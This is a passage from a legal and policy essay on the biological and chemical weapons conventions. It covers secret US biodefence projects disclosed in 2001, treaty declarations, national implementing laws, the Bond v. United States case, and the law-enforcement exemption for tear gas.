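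The CWC limits secret defensive research by capping the amount of Schedule 1 chemicals a member may hold, subjecting members to inspections, and requiring them to send the OPCW information on their protective programmes every year. The BWC has no binding equivalent of these measures, so most of the argument over defensive research has been about biology.

### Research and development

Article I of the BWC does not list research among the acts it forbids. Britain's draft of July 1969 would have forbidden research aimed at producing the banned weapons, and in an earlier paper Britain had proposed opening suspicious research to international investigation. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left out the word "research", as the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*.

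A scientist may therefore study how a germ causes disease, or simulate an attack on a computer, without breaching Article I, even if a weapons designer would find the results useful. Tuzmukhamedov concludes that the treaty does not ban research into defences, whether or not defence counts as a peaceful purpose. But if an experiment needs a live culture, someone has to produce or acquire it, and that culture needs a justification like any other.

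The difficult cases fall between research and development, because governments have never agreed where one ends and the other begins. When the Nixon administration renounced biological weapons in November 1969, it confined its programme to defensive work but still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. Leitenberg asks how a government with this policy can recognise anyone else's offensive programme. In 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, accused Cuba of a limited offensive research effort and offered no evidence. Other officials told reporters that Cuba had experimented with anthrax, but American laboratories had done the same for decades.

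In 1970 Leitenberg looked for features that distinguish offensive research from defensive research. He thought an observer could perhaps tell them apart, but largely by already knowing or suspecting the purpose of the country's whole programme, and he admitted that this was circular. Outsiders can easily misjudge research. In 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, accused German military laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because they held tularemia bacteria with genes for antibiotic resistance. The genes were ordinary research markers and were already in the strain when it came from a Swedish laboratory. The group later accepted that the German army had no aggressive intention.

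### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) reported in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that the projects had begun under President Bill Clinton and that George W. Bush's administration intended to expand them.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran a project called Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small germ bombs of Soviet design, and it tried to obtain one itself. When that failed, it had a model built, and the contractor Battelle used a harmless substitute to test how the model would spread germs. Intelligence officials said the device lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

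In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available parts. It wanted to know whether a terrorist could do this unnoticed and whether such a plant would give off detectable signs. This project also used only harmless organisms.

Jefferson was a wider study of germ threats under the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. Russian scientists reported in 1997 that they had made an anthrax strain that overcame their own vaccine in hamsters. Russia did not supply a promised sample, so the agency planned to recreate the strain and test the American vaccine against it. The security scholar Christian Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, describes this work as already done in early 2001. But the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said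 on the day of the Times report that nobody in the United States had yet made the strain, and Leitenberg dates the final approval to that October.

Former officials told the Times that the Pentagon had not reported the Nevada plant to the White House, and that nobody had briefed Clinton on any of the programmes.

### Was the work lawful?

Clarke argued that the BWC allows purely defensive work and lets a country keep small amounts of a known agent to study protection against it. She also pointed to legal reviews and briefings for Congress. According to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001), a State Department record of her briefing, she attributed the phrase "small, limited quantities" to the treaty. The treaty does not contain those words, and it requires a justification for even a small amount.

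Her argument is strongest for Jefferson. The government could name a published threat, it had a vaccine to test, and Enemark reports that it planned to make a gram or less. Even so, Leitenberg reports that the army's infectious disease institute had earlier declined to repeat the Russian experiment because it might violate the treaty. The CIA had also considered the work, but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was turning the strain into a weapon.

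Enemark calls the legality of Bacchus "at best questionable", because the agency had assembled everything needed for a biological weapon except a dangerous germ. That judgment seems too strict. Growing a small batch of harmless organisms to learn how to detect secret production plants has a protective justification. The treaty's hardware clause covers equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, and a fermenter only grows them.

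Clear Vision is much harder to defend. CIA lawyers held that it was lawful because the intent was defensive, and a joint review by several departments, led by a White House lawyer, reached the same conclusion. A State Department official objected that the ban on weapons ruled out even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

This objection rests on a difference between the two paragraphs of Article I. Paragraph 1 allows germs and toxins that have a protective justification, but paragraph 2, which covers hardware, has no such exception and depends on what a device is "designed" to do. Enemark argues that a device's design doesn't depend on what its owner plans to do with it, since a rifle used to stir paint was still designed to fire bullets. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, explains that the treaty might treat germs and hardware differently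 because germs have both peaceful and hostile uses, while hardly anyone has a peaceful use for a germ bomb.

The clause covers equipment as well as weapons, so a model without a fuse could still fall under it. The government could also argue that its engineers had designed the model for the laboratory and not for war, but anyone who copies a bomb also copies its design. The CIA's original plan to buy a real bomb would have been no safer legally, because Article I also forbids members to acquire such devices. Under this strict reading, a state museum could not keep an old germ bomb on display, an awkward result that Enemark accepts.

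James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, told the Times that the research, as its reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". But according to Enemark, Leonard also said the negotiators never meant to legitimise building delivery devices for defence. On the treaty's wording alone, the State Department official had the better case. The federal criminal statute on biological weapons exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes, which may have encouraged the CIA's lawyers, but a government cannot use its own statute to excuse a breach of a treaty.

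### Arguments over threat assessment

Officials call this kind of work threat assessment, which means finding out what an attacker could do, sometimes by trying part of it. The United States expanded this work after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001, killing five people. The Department of Homeland Security set up the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center to do it and planned a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

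Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, defend such research as a critical part of biodefence, because policymakers can use a good assessment to decide which countermeasures to fund. Secrecy can also be useful. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, describes a threat to the American water supply that officials could counter by changing a technical standard. The government issued the new standard without explaining why, so it fixed the weakness without revealing it. Supporters conclude that research of this kind is lawful if its intent is defensive, its quantities are small, and lawyers check it properly.

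Rivals cannot see intent. In 2004 the new centre's deputy director summarised its tasks in a slide as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that the same words would describe an offensive programme. American officials judged other countries by such signs. In 2005 the State Department cited published Chinese studies of airborne germs in a report accusing China of violating the BWC. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, a European official told Brugger (2001) that the American projects would make it much easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefence.

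Critics also doubt that the research is a good way to prepare. An attacker could modify germs in so many ways that defenders are unlikely to guess the right one, and the defenders may create a danger that nobody else had thought of. Okutani finds a precedent in the Second World War, when American advisers insisted that defence required knowledge of offence and assumed that Germany had a comparable biological programme. It did not, and the American and British programmes were far more sophisticated than those of their enemies. The American effort produced one successful vaccine, against the cattle disease rinderpest. Researchers on that project considered the virus's use as a weapon only after they had solved the main defensive problems. The precedent is imperfect because the wartime programme was also meant to build weapons.

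Rosenberg warns that states could pursue a secret arms race under the guise of defensive research. That is plausible, but neither she nor Enemark names a government that copied the American projects. Other states may distrust even an open programme. After 1969 the American army kept its biodefence work unclassified, and foreign scientists took part. Yet Ken Alibek, the Soviet defector, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed a word of Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

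There is less disagreement about research on threats that already exist. Enemark accepts that recreating a known strain to test a vaccine can be a protective purpose, but he presumes that inventing a new strain breaches Article I, because there is no threat to protect against. Supporters of such research could answer that a defence prepared only after an attack comes too late. But that argument would justify making almost any germ someone could imagine, so the protective exemption would exclude very little.

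### Declarations, legal reviews and visits

In 1986 BWC members agreed to "confidence-building measures", a yearly exchange of information to reduce suspicion, and in 1991 they extended them. Members are asked to report on biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. Each declaration is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, according to *How to submit*, a page from the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit. The commitment is political, so a country does not break the law if it submits nothing.

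Participation has improved. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025), a civil society network, counted 106 declarations in 2023, 113 in 2024, which is about three-fifths of the membership, and 101 partway through 2025. But a country can file a declaration that omits important projects. The American declarations did not mention Clear Vision, Bacchus or Jefferson. The form covers facilities that devote a "substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence, and Leitenberg thinks the government relied on that wording to omit them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC confidence-building measures* that many declarations are not freely available and that few people analyse them.

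Governments can also have their own lawyers check the work. Under a 2005 directive, the Department of Homeland Security reviews every relevant project before funding it. Project leaders explain the threat and answer 22 questions. Staff who are independent of the research then sort the projects into three categories. Uncontroversial projects get a short written summary, while those most likely to raise doubts about their purpose go to a group of senior officials, who must sign off on them. By July 2007 the group had met four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, according to Okutani.

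This is an improvement on the 1990s, when nobody was responsible for checking all such projects against the treaty. But one question on the checklist, which Okutani reprints, is whether a project involves a delivery system "for use as a weapon". That wording comes from the American statute rather than Article I, so the leader of another project like Clear Vision could answer no. A separate question about spraying devices would probably bring such a project to the senior officials' attention, but they might then adopt the CIA's legal reading. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) records another criticism, that one department should not be the only judge of its own programme. Foreign governments also cannot see the review, so it does little to reassure them.

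Some states have tried to address this through peer review, in which a country invites foreign experts to look at its laboratories and system of controls. France hosted a pilot exercise in 2013, and Germany, Morocco, Georgia and the Benelux countries later held their own. These visits can build trust in an honest programme, but they are unlikely to expose a hidden one because they are voluntary and the host decides what to show.

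In November 2002 nine non-governmental organisations proposed a code of conduct that would let governments keep the results of defensive research secret, but not its type or location. That rule would have required the United States to disclose that it was testing a model bomb, but not how well the bomb worked. The code would also have banned building the bomb and creating new germs to assess threats. The United States had rejected the 2001 protocol partly for fear of exposing its biodefence work. The risk is real, but the 2001 case offers little evidence for it. Rosenberg notes that after the Times had described all three projects, the Pentagon said it had lost no critical information.

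## How has the criterion fared in national law and in court?

A treaty binds states, so a prosecutor who wants to charge someone for keeping a home-made poison usually needs a national law. Article VI of the CWC contains the general duty to confine toxic chemicals to permitted purposes, and Article VII sets out what national law must do. A member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, back the prohibition with criminal penalties, and extend those penalties to its own citizens abroad. It must also "not permit" forbidden activity in any place under its control. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, interprets "not permit" as a duty to enforce the ban actively.

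Article IV of the BWC is vaguer. It tells members to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of biological weapons, but does not mention criminal law (UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes the article in full). In 2004 the UN Security Council partly filled this gap with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt laws against private groups and individuals who seek these weapons. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023), a survey, found a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons over the same period.

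### Copying the definition

Sims argues that national laws must include the general purpose criterion, not only the Schedules. Pearson records that the CWC's members agreed on this in 2003.

*The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Government of India, 2000) repeats the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon and its four permitted purposes almost word for word, and forbids any person to make, keep or use such a weapon. It also lets India's National Authority limit how much of a scheduled chemical, or of many unscheduled organic chemicals, a person may hold for permitted purposes. A company can therefore have a definite limit to follow, while the general ban still covers smaller amounts held for a hostile purpose.

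Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 restates the treaty's definition with a slight change. The treaty makes types and quantities a separate condition, but a British court takes them into account when deciding what the accused intended. Someone who bought far too much of a pesticide for a sincerely peaceful purpose could therefore fail the treaty's test without committing the British offence. That seems reasonable for a criminal law with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

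The Act also applies to public servants. Sims recounts that campaigners wanted to stop anyone using government service as an excuse, and pointed to Australian and Canadian laws that already bound the state. Section 37 accordingly puts defence scientists, soldiers and ministers under the same prohibitions as everyone else. This may matter more than the definition in the case of a secret programme, because its staff would be committing a crime at home even if no foreign government found out.

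A government can copy the treaty's definition into its own law and still claim a right to refuse inspections that the treaty doesn't give it. Section 4 of India's Act lets ministers refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if they consider it contrary to national security or economic interests. The American implementing law also lets the president refuse inspections on security grounds.

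### How many countries have adequate laws?

According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the CWC's 193 members had reported passing laws to carry out the treaty as of 31 July 2025. Of these, 130 had laws covering everything the OPCW treats as the minimum, including definitions, prohibitions, penalties and controls on scheduled chemicals, and 36 had partial laws. The other 27 members had no law or had not reported one.

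According to Sims, only 42 members had laws covering all the key areas in 2003, though the OPCW used a different standard then. Progress has since slowed. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues noted in *NGO Joint Statement* (2025) that only two more countries had reached the minimum than a year earlier. Most of them work for VERTIC, which helps governments draft such laws.

By mid-2025, 148 countries had reported to the OPCW that their laws fully define chemical weapons, but only 139 had reported a full definition of permitted purposes. So at least nine had the first definition without the second, and their courts may have to decide for themselves which uses are exempt. All these figures come from governments' own reports and do not measure enforcement.

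Only 82 members had confirmed that their laws reflected the 2020 additions to Schedule 1, which included Novichok agents. That gap is less serious in countries that have copied the general definition into their laws, because keeping a Novichok agent to commit murder is illegal there anyway.

The BWC has no inspectorate to keep a similar tally. VERTIC's *Legislative analysis tool* (2021) lists 137 separate measures for a complete biological weapons law to cover.

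### Bond v. United States

The best-known court case on the criterion concerns Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. In 2006 she discovered that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked and bought another toxic chemical, used in printing photographs, from Amazon. Over several months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and put the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob.

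Both chemicals could kill in large enough doses, but Bond wanted to give Haynes a rash. Haynes usually noticed the powder and avoided it, though she once burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. Local authorities did not pursue the matter, but federal postal inspectors investigated because there was powder on the mailbox, and their cameras caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

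The charge against Bond fitted the wording of the 1998 statute that implements the CWC in the United States. The statute uses the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, and both of Bond's chemicals met it. It exempts only permitted purposes, and hurting a rival is not a peaceful, protective, military or law enforcement purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) finds "little doubt" that a literal reading covered her conduct. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on that basis, though it called the decision to prosecute puzzling.

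On 2 June 2014 all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn the conviction, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, began with the American constitution's division of power, under which the states deal with most crime and the federal government may act only under specific powers. He would not assume that Congress had meant to take over local assault cases unless it had clearly said so.

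The government replied that the definition did say so. Roberts found it ambiguous because it was so much broader than the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon". Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS reads chemical weapons statute narrowly, avoiding constitutional issue* (2014) quotes his view that "an educated user of English" would not describe Bond's crime that way. He added that a literal reading would make a parent a criminal for considering poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. Pennsylvania could punish Bond under its own laws, and Roberts saw no sign that Congress had wanted more than that when it carried out a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism.

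Justice Antonin Scalia thought it "clear beyond doubt" that the statute covered Bond. Congress had defined "chemical weapon", so in his view the everyday meaning was irrelevant. He called the majority's approach "result-driven antitextualism", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. He also argued that the new test was unworkable, because it depended on both the chemical and the circumstances, and nobody could know in advance which acts were crimes. He asked whether poisoning a goldfish, if not otherwise a federal crime, would become one if the fish belonged to a congressman and the poisoning was a threat. Scalia would have overturned the conviction on constitutional grounds, because he thought the power to make treaties did not include a power to pass laws carrying them out. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito also thought the prosecution unconstitutional.

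Scalia had the better reading of the definition. As Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* argues, a definition that broad looks like the clear statement the majority wanted from Congress. Dorf on Law's *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (2014) warns that Roberts may have planted a "time bomb" for other federal laws in areas that states usually regulate. But the majority relied on American federalism and did not decide what the CWC means, so courts in Britain or India have little reason to follow its ruling.

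The treaty's scope is wider than the majority's description suggests. Rietiker (2014), in *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*, concludes that the treaty covers Bond's conduct because the ban applies "under any circumstances" and does not require a war. He still thinks the prosecution was disproportionate, and argues that the United States could have declined to prosecute her without breaking the treaty, since governments may decide which offences are worth prosecuting.

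Prosecutors could still use the American statute after the ruling in Bond v. United States. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the chemical weapons conviction of a man who had put mercury on food in a hospital cafeteria in Albany, New York. However, the Bond ruling left uncertainty about small cases, especially before anyone is hurt. Pennsylvania could charge Bond with assault after she spread the powder, but ordinary criminal law is less suited to someone who only keeps a poison and plans to use it. The criterion covers that person as soon as they form a hostile purpose.

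### Does the definition make ordinary crimes into weapons offences?

The appeals court in Bond's case was half right to complain that the statute turned every kitchen cupboard into a potential cache of chemical weapons. The cupboard is full of toxic chemicals, but they are not weapons while their owner keeps them for cleaning. The objection is much stronger when someone uses a household chemical to hurt another person, because the definition treats a spiteful neighbour and a terrorist alike. Neither has a permitted purpose, and the treaty has no exception for minor harm.

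It would be risky for a law to count every purpose unrelated to war as "peaceful", because that would exempt an assassin's poison as well as Bond's powder. Congress did add one narrow exception for personal defence devices such as pepper spray, which covers a common case without changing the rest of the definition.

A minimum quantity would exclude many petty cases but has a similar drawback. In the late 1990s the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group led by Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, drafted a treaty on individual criminal liability. The group's *Commentary to the Draft Convention* rejects any threshold because anyone who deliberately stayed below it would have a "safe harbor". The drafters preferred to let the prosecuting state decide whether a case was trivial.

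Rietiker also relies on prosecutors' judgement, but Bond's case shows how that can fail. Local officials declined to charge her, and federal prosecutors then charged her under a law that has no maximum prison term. Britain reduces this danger by requiring the Attorney General's consent for prosecutions in England and Wales. Judges can also give light sentences for minor harm, though the stigma of a chemical weapons conviction remains.

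Another problem, according to Rietiker, is that the treaty's duties are too vague to serve as criminal law without more detail. This matters little for Bond, who knew she was trying to injure someone, but it is more serious for a chemist with an innocent purpose who has to guess how large a stock a court will accept. Numerical limits like those India allows can help the chemist, and so can Britain's rule that a large stock is only evidence of intention.

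### The 2001 change to American biological weapons law

American law on biological weapons originally required proof of a hostile purpose. A 1990 statute made it a crime to possess a germ or toxin "for use as a weapon". In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist links, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Owning them was not in itself a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for the false statements he had made to get them.

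The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001 during the anthrax letter attacks, also made it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that is not "reasonably justified", in the circumstances, by a protective, research or other peaceful purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with life for the original offence. The new offence does not cover germs that nobody has removed from their natural surroundings, such as anthrax in a farmer's soil.

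This brought the statute much closer to Article I of the BWC, under which the legality of a holding depends on whether it has a justification. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the owner planned an attack, but they must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the owner had no reasonable peaceful justification. The formal burden of proof therefore stays with the prosecution. In practice, some of it has shifted to the owner, because someone who offers no explanation for a flask of plague bacteria now faces a serious risk of conviction.

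People whose purposes are unusual but harmless may also have to explain themselves more. In 2004 federal agents investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, under the biological weapons statute after police noticed laboratory equipment in his home. He used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions. He was never charged with a weapons offence, but a grand jury charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge did not dismiss that case until 2008.

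### A treaty to prosecute individuals

National laws leave gaps between countries. The CWC requires a member to punish its own citizens for offences abroad, but neither it nor the BWC requires a member to prosecute a foreigner who used poison elsewhere and then entered its territory. Neither treaty deals with extradition. The Harvard Sussex draft would close these gaps by making it an international crime for anyone knowingly to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons. Countries that joined would have to be able to try anyone on their territory who had used such weapons, wherever the attack took place.

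The draft takes its definitions from the BWC and CWC, including the general purpose criterion. Because individuals could go to prison under it, it adds safeguards that treaties between states do not need. The accused must have acted knowingly, and has a defence if they "reasonably believed" that the conduct was lawful. A junior technician who thought a secret project was making vaccines could use this defence. Holding an official position or following a superior's orders would not be a defence by itself.

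The drafters also resisted a narrower approach covering only the use of biological weapons with "lethal intent". OPCW Synthesis' *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001) argues that such a limit would legitimise weapons meant to disable people without killing them, and that the test should be hostile intent. The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002, and Britain expressed support later that year, but governments have not turned it into a treaty.

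## What does the exemption for law enforcement allow?

Law enforcement is the only one of the CWC's four permitted purposes that lets someone deliberately use a chemical's toxic effects on an unwilling person. The treaty's drafters had to allow this because police forces around the world use tear gas. But governments finished the treaty without agreeing on what law enforcement means, so they still argue about which chemicals the exemption covers, who may use them and where.

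### The three provisions

Article II(9)(d) lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the permitted purposes. Article II(7) defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is on none of the Schedules and that rapidly causes "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects" that disappear soon after exposure ends. CS, a common tear gas, fits this definition. In Article I(5), each member promises "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".

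The police may use CS on a rioting crowd, but an army may not use it on enemy troops. The treaty is much less clear about cases between these two. The phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, but the treaty does not specify what else. It defines riot control agents but does not specify whether police may use anything stronger. Article I(5) bans the use of these agents in war but does not mention making or storing them for war.

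### The 1992 negotiations

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use in war of irritant gases that police may use on their own citizens. Adolf von Wagner, the German ambassador who chaired the final negotiations, explained why in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He argued that if armies could use irritants, they might develop a new generation of "non-lethal" chemical weapons, and other governments would have great trouble telling these weapons, and the units trained to use them, from the "real" ones.

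Governments had disagreed for years about riot control agents. In 1984, the United States proposed exempting them from the definition of a chemical weapon altogether. Von Wagner wrote that delegations came close to consensus only in the last week before he presented his June draft, which contained Article I(5). Some delegations also wanted governments to declare the toxicity of their riot control agents and the munitions they used, while others resisted declaring the agents at all. They compromised by requiring governments to declare only the names of the chemicals they hold for riot control.

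The permitted purpose changed too. Von Wagner's first draft, which the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) dates to 18 May, referred to "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". The final text omits the first "domestic". According to Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson (1994), in *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, published in the bulletin they edited, a minority of states wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond ordinary police work. Others wanted to keep "domestic" and rule out uses like those of the Vietnam War, when American forces used CS in combat. One state needed to protect its practice of executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. With an August deadline, negotiators had no time to find anything better than an ambiguous phrase.

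The two editors asked, "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?" The negotiating record does not settle these questions, because each side in the later dispute can cite governments that wanted its interpretation.

### Is tear gas a chemical weapon?

Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the negotiations, told the Senate in 1994 that riot control agents "themselves are not considered chemical weapons". He argued that the treaty defines them separately for this reason. On this view, Article I(5) is the only restriction on them.

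There is a good case for this. Lawyers normally assume that every clause of a treaty has some effect. If tear gas fired at enemy troops were already a chemical weapon, the general ban would cover it and Article I(5) would be unnecessary. The treaty also has a separate, much lighter declaration rule for riot control agents, and governments negotiated over them separately until the end of the talks.

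The Harvard law professor Abram Chayes, the lawyer Justin Smith and Meselson rejected this view in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They argued that riot control agents are toxic chemicals under the treaty because they cause temporary incapacitation, so anyone who holds them needs a permitted purpose. The United States had long maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas, and they thought the drafters wrote Article I(5) to prevent the same argument about the CWC, even though the treaty already implied the rule.

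Their main example is a stockpile of 105-millimetre howitzer shells filled with a riot control agent. Since the filling is a toxic chemical, the next step is to look for a permitted purpose:

- **Peaceful purposes.** Industry, farming, research and medicine have no use for a stockpile of gas shells.
- **Protective purposes.** An army might need a few shells to train its own soldiers to operate in gas, but this would not justify a stockpile.
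- **Military purposes that do not rely on toxicity.** Firing the shells at an enemy does rely on it, and the shells have no other obvious military use.
- **Law enforcement.** Police have no legitimate reason to fire artillery at a crowd.

None of the four purposes justifies the stockpile, so the shells are chemical weapons. The government must declare and destroy them even if it never fires one. If Ledogar was right, the same government could make as many shells as it liked, test them and supply them to its allies. It would break the treaty only when someone fired them in war. Chayes, Meselson and Smith point out that this is close to the old position under the Geneva Protocol, which banned use but not possession.

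The example stretches the treaty's wording slightly. It counts a howitzer shell as the wrong "type" for police work, but the types-and-quantities test applies to chemicals, and CS in a shell is the same chemical as CS in a police grenade. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, because putting tear gas in artillery shells is strong evidence that the owner intends to use it in war. Without a permitted purpose for the gas, the treaty's munitions clause covers the shells as well.

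Chayes and his colleagues have the better reading. The argument about unnecessary clauses also works against Ledogar, because the drafters would have had little reason to list riot control as a permitted purpose if riot control agents had not needed one. Von Wagner's note also supports Chayes's reading. He recorded a common view that the treaty should ban the "preparation and application" of any method of warfare that depends on toxicity, and filling shells with gas is preparation. Accepting this reading would have required the United States to give up little, since Chayes and his colleagues thought the treaty permitted virtually all the uses of tear gas that the country then intended.

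### Which chemicals may the police use?

On the broadest reading, police may use any toxic chemical that is not on Schedule 1. A more cautious version would also exclude chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3. Supporters can argue that Article II(9)(d) refers to law enforcement in general, although the drafters had defined riot control agents two paragraphs earlier and could have used that term. The drafters also excluded law enforcement from the permitted uses of Schedule 1 chemicals. That exclusion would have been unnecessary if police could use only riot control agents, because no scheduled chemical can be one. Executions also support the broad reading, because the effects of lethal injection drugs do not wear off, so the drugs cannot be riot control agents.

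David Fidler, an American international lawyer, largely accepts this reading of the text. *The meaning of Moscow* examines the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, which made the question urgent when Russian forces used an incapacitating drug. He does not think the treaty confines police to riot control agents, but he looks to other law, especially human rights law, to limit what else they may use.

Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed a much narrower rule, under which a chemical would be of a type consistent with law enforcement only if it met the definition of a riot control agent. They worried that several countries were developing new disabling chemicals, which were unlikely to be on any Schedule. A government has to name the chemicals it holds for riot control but need not declare those it holds for other kinds of law enforcement. If each government could also decide for itself what law enforcement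 required, the general purpose criterion would have little force. They added that international law already bars governments from using chemicals with long-term effects on civilians and depriving people of their liberty without a fair trial.

These are good reasons for adopting a narrow rule, but they don't show that governments adopted one in 1992. The narrow rule also needed an exception that would let courts order executions with any chemical outside Schedule 1. If a lethal drug can be the right type of chemical for one kind of law enforcement, then a chemical doesn't have to be a riot control agent to be the right type.

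A more natural way to apply the types-and-quantities test is to compare the chemical with the particular task. A lethal drug may suit an execution, where executions are lawful, but not riot control, and a police force could not justify keeping tonnes of it. This approach leaves open whether some new chemical might suit a task that tear gas cannot do. The narrow rule would be easier to apply, because officials could check a chemical against a definition without assessing each police operation.

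The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches nearly the same result as the narrow rule, but it relies on other law as well as the CWC. According to Arms Control Law's *Incapacitating chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012), the ICRC concedes that Article II(9)(d) does not specify which chemicals police may use. But the ICRC's *Toxic chemicals as weapons for law enforcement* argues that the chemical and biological weapons treaties, human rights law and drug control law together leave "little room, if any" for chemicals other than riot control agents. The drug treaties of 1961 and 1971 are relevant because many substances that could knock people out are controlled medicines.

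This is a stronger argument than one based on a single ambiguous phrase. Its weakness is that different bodies enforce human rights law and the CWC. If police violated human rights law by using an anaesthetic, a human rights court might condemn them, but that would not automatically make the drug a chemical weapon or require their government to destroy its stock. Lawyers could try to connect the two sets of rules by arguing that "law enforcement" in the CWC means lawful enforcement, since countries are supposed to interpret a treaty in light of their other obligations.

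Members could have ended the dispute by agreeing on what "law enforcement" means. Before their second review conference, held in 2008, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Incapacitating Chemicals and the Law Enforcement Provision* urged them to set up a working group on that definition and on objective ways to decide which chemicals are consistent with law enforcement. They did not settle either question, but in 2021 they decided that law enforcement does not cover the aerosolised use of drugs that act on the central nervous system.

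As a smaller reform, governments could declare every chemical they hold for law enforcement. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2002) argued that secrecy about chemical weapons breeds dread and suspicion, which could renew other states' interest in such weapons. Declarations would let other members know which chemicals to ask about, although they would not establish whether a chemical was lawful.

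### Whose law, and where?

The missing word "domestic" matters in practice because soldiers sometimes do police work abroad. An occupying army has to keep order in the territory it controls, and peacekeepers may face a violent crowd. If they can't use tear gas, they may have only rifles. In 1995 a member of the British parliament asked what the treaty would mean for British forces, including peacekeepers. The defence minister Nicholas Soames replied that the treaty would ban riot control agents as a method of warfare and allow them for law enforcement, but he didn't say which category peacekeeping belonged to (UK Parliament, 1995).

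Chayes, Meselson and Smith based their answer on the existing rules about where a state may enforce its own law. A government can do so on its own territory, on ships that fly its flag, in territory it occupies, and in another country that consents. Sending agents with tear gas into a neighbouring country without its consent would not count as law enforcement. United Nations forces would need specific approval to use toxic chemicals, and a general authorisation to use "all necessary means" would not be enough. These limits were meant to stop individual governments from appointing themselves enforcers of international law, since almost any invader could claim to be punishing a violation.

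They added a condition that applies everywhere. Using a chemical as a method of warfare cannot also count as law enforcement. Otherwise a government fighting a civil war could gas the rebels by arguing that rebellion is a crime. The condition still allows policing during a war. The ICRC's *The use of weapons and equipment in law enforcement operations* (2020) notes that law enforcement continues during armed conflicts, and that officials must still try non-violent means first.

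To separate the two, the authors proposed that armies should never use a chemical's toxicity against enemy combatants, whatever their reason. Against other people, it would count as a method of warfare only if it served a specific military objective. They tested this on Executive Order 11850, which President Gerald Ford issued in 1975. The order renounces the first use of riot control agents in war but allows them "in defensive military modes to save lives", and gives four examples:

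- **Rioting prisoners of war.** The authors would allow tear gas, because prisoners are no longer combatants and guards are keeping order.
- **Attackers who hide behind civilians.** They would forbid it, because the gas would also affect enemy fighters and strip them of their cover.
- **Rescuing aircrews in remote areas.** They would allow it in some places, as long as the rescuers did not use it on enemy combatants.
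- **Protecting convoys behind the front.** They would allow it against rioters and bandits but not against an organised force taking part in the war.

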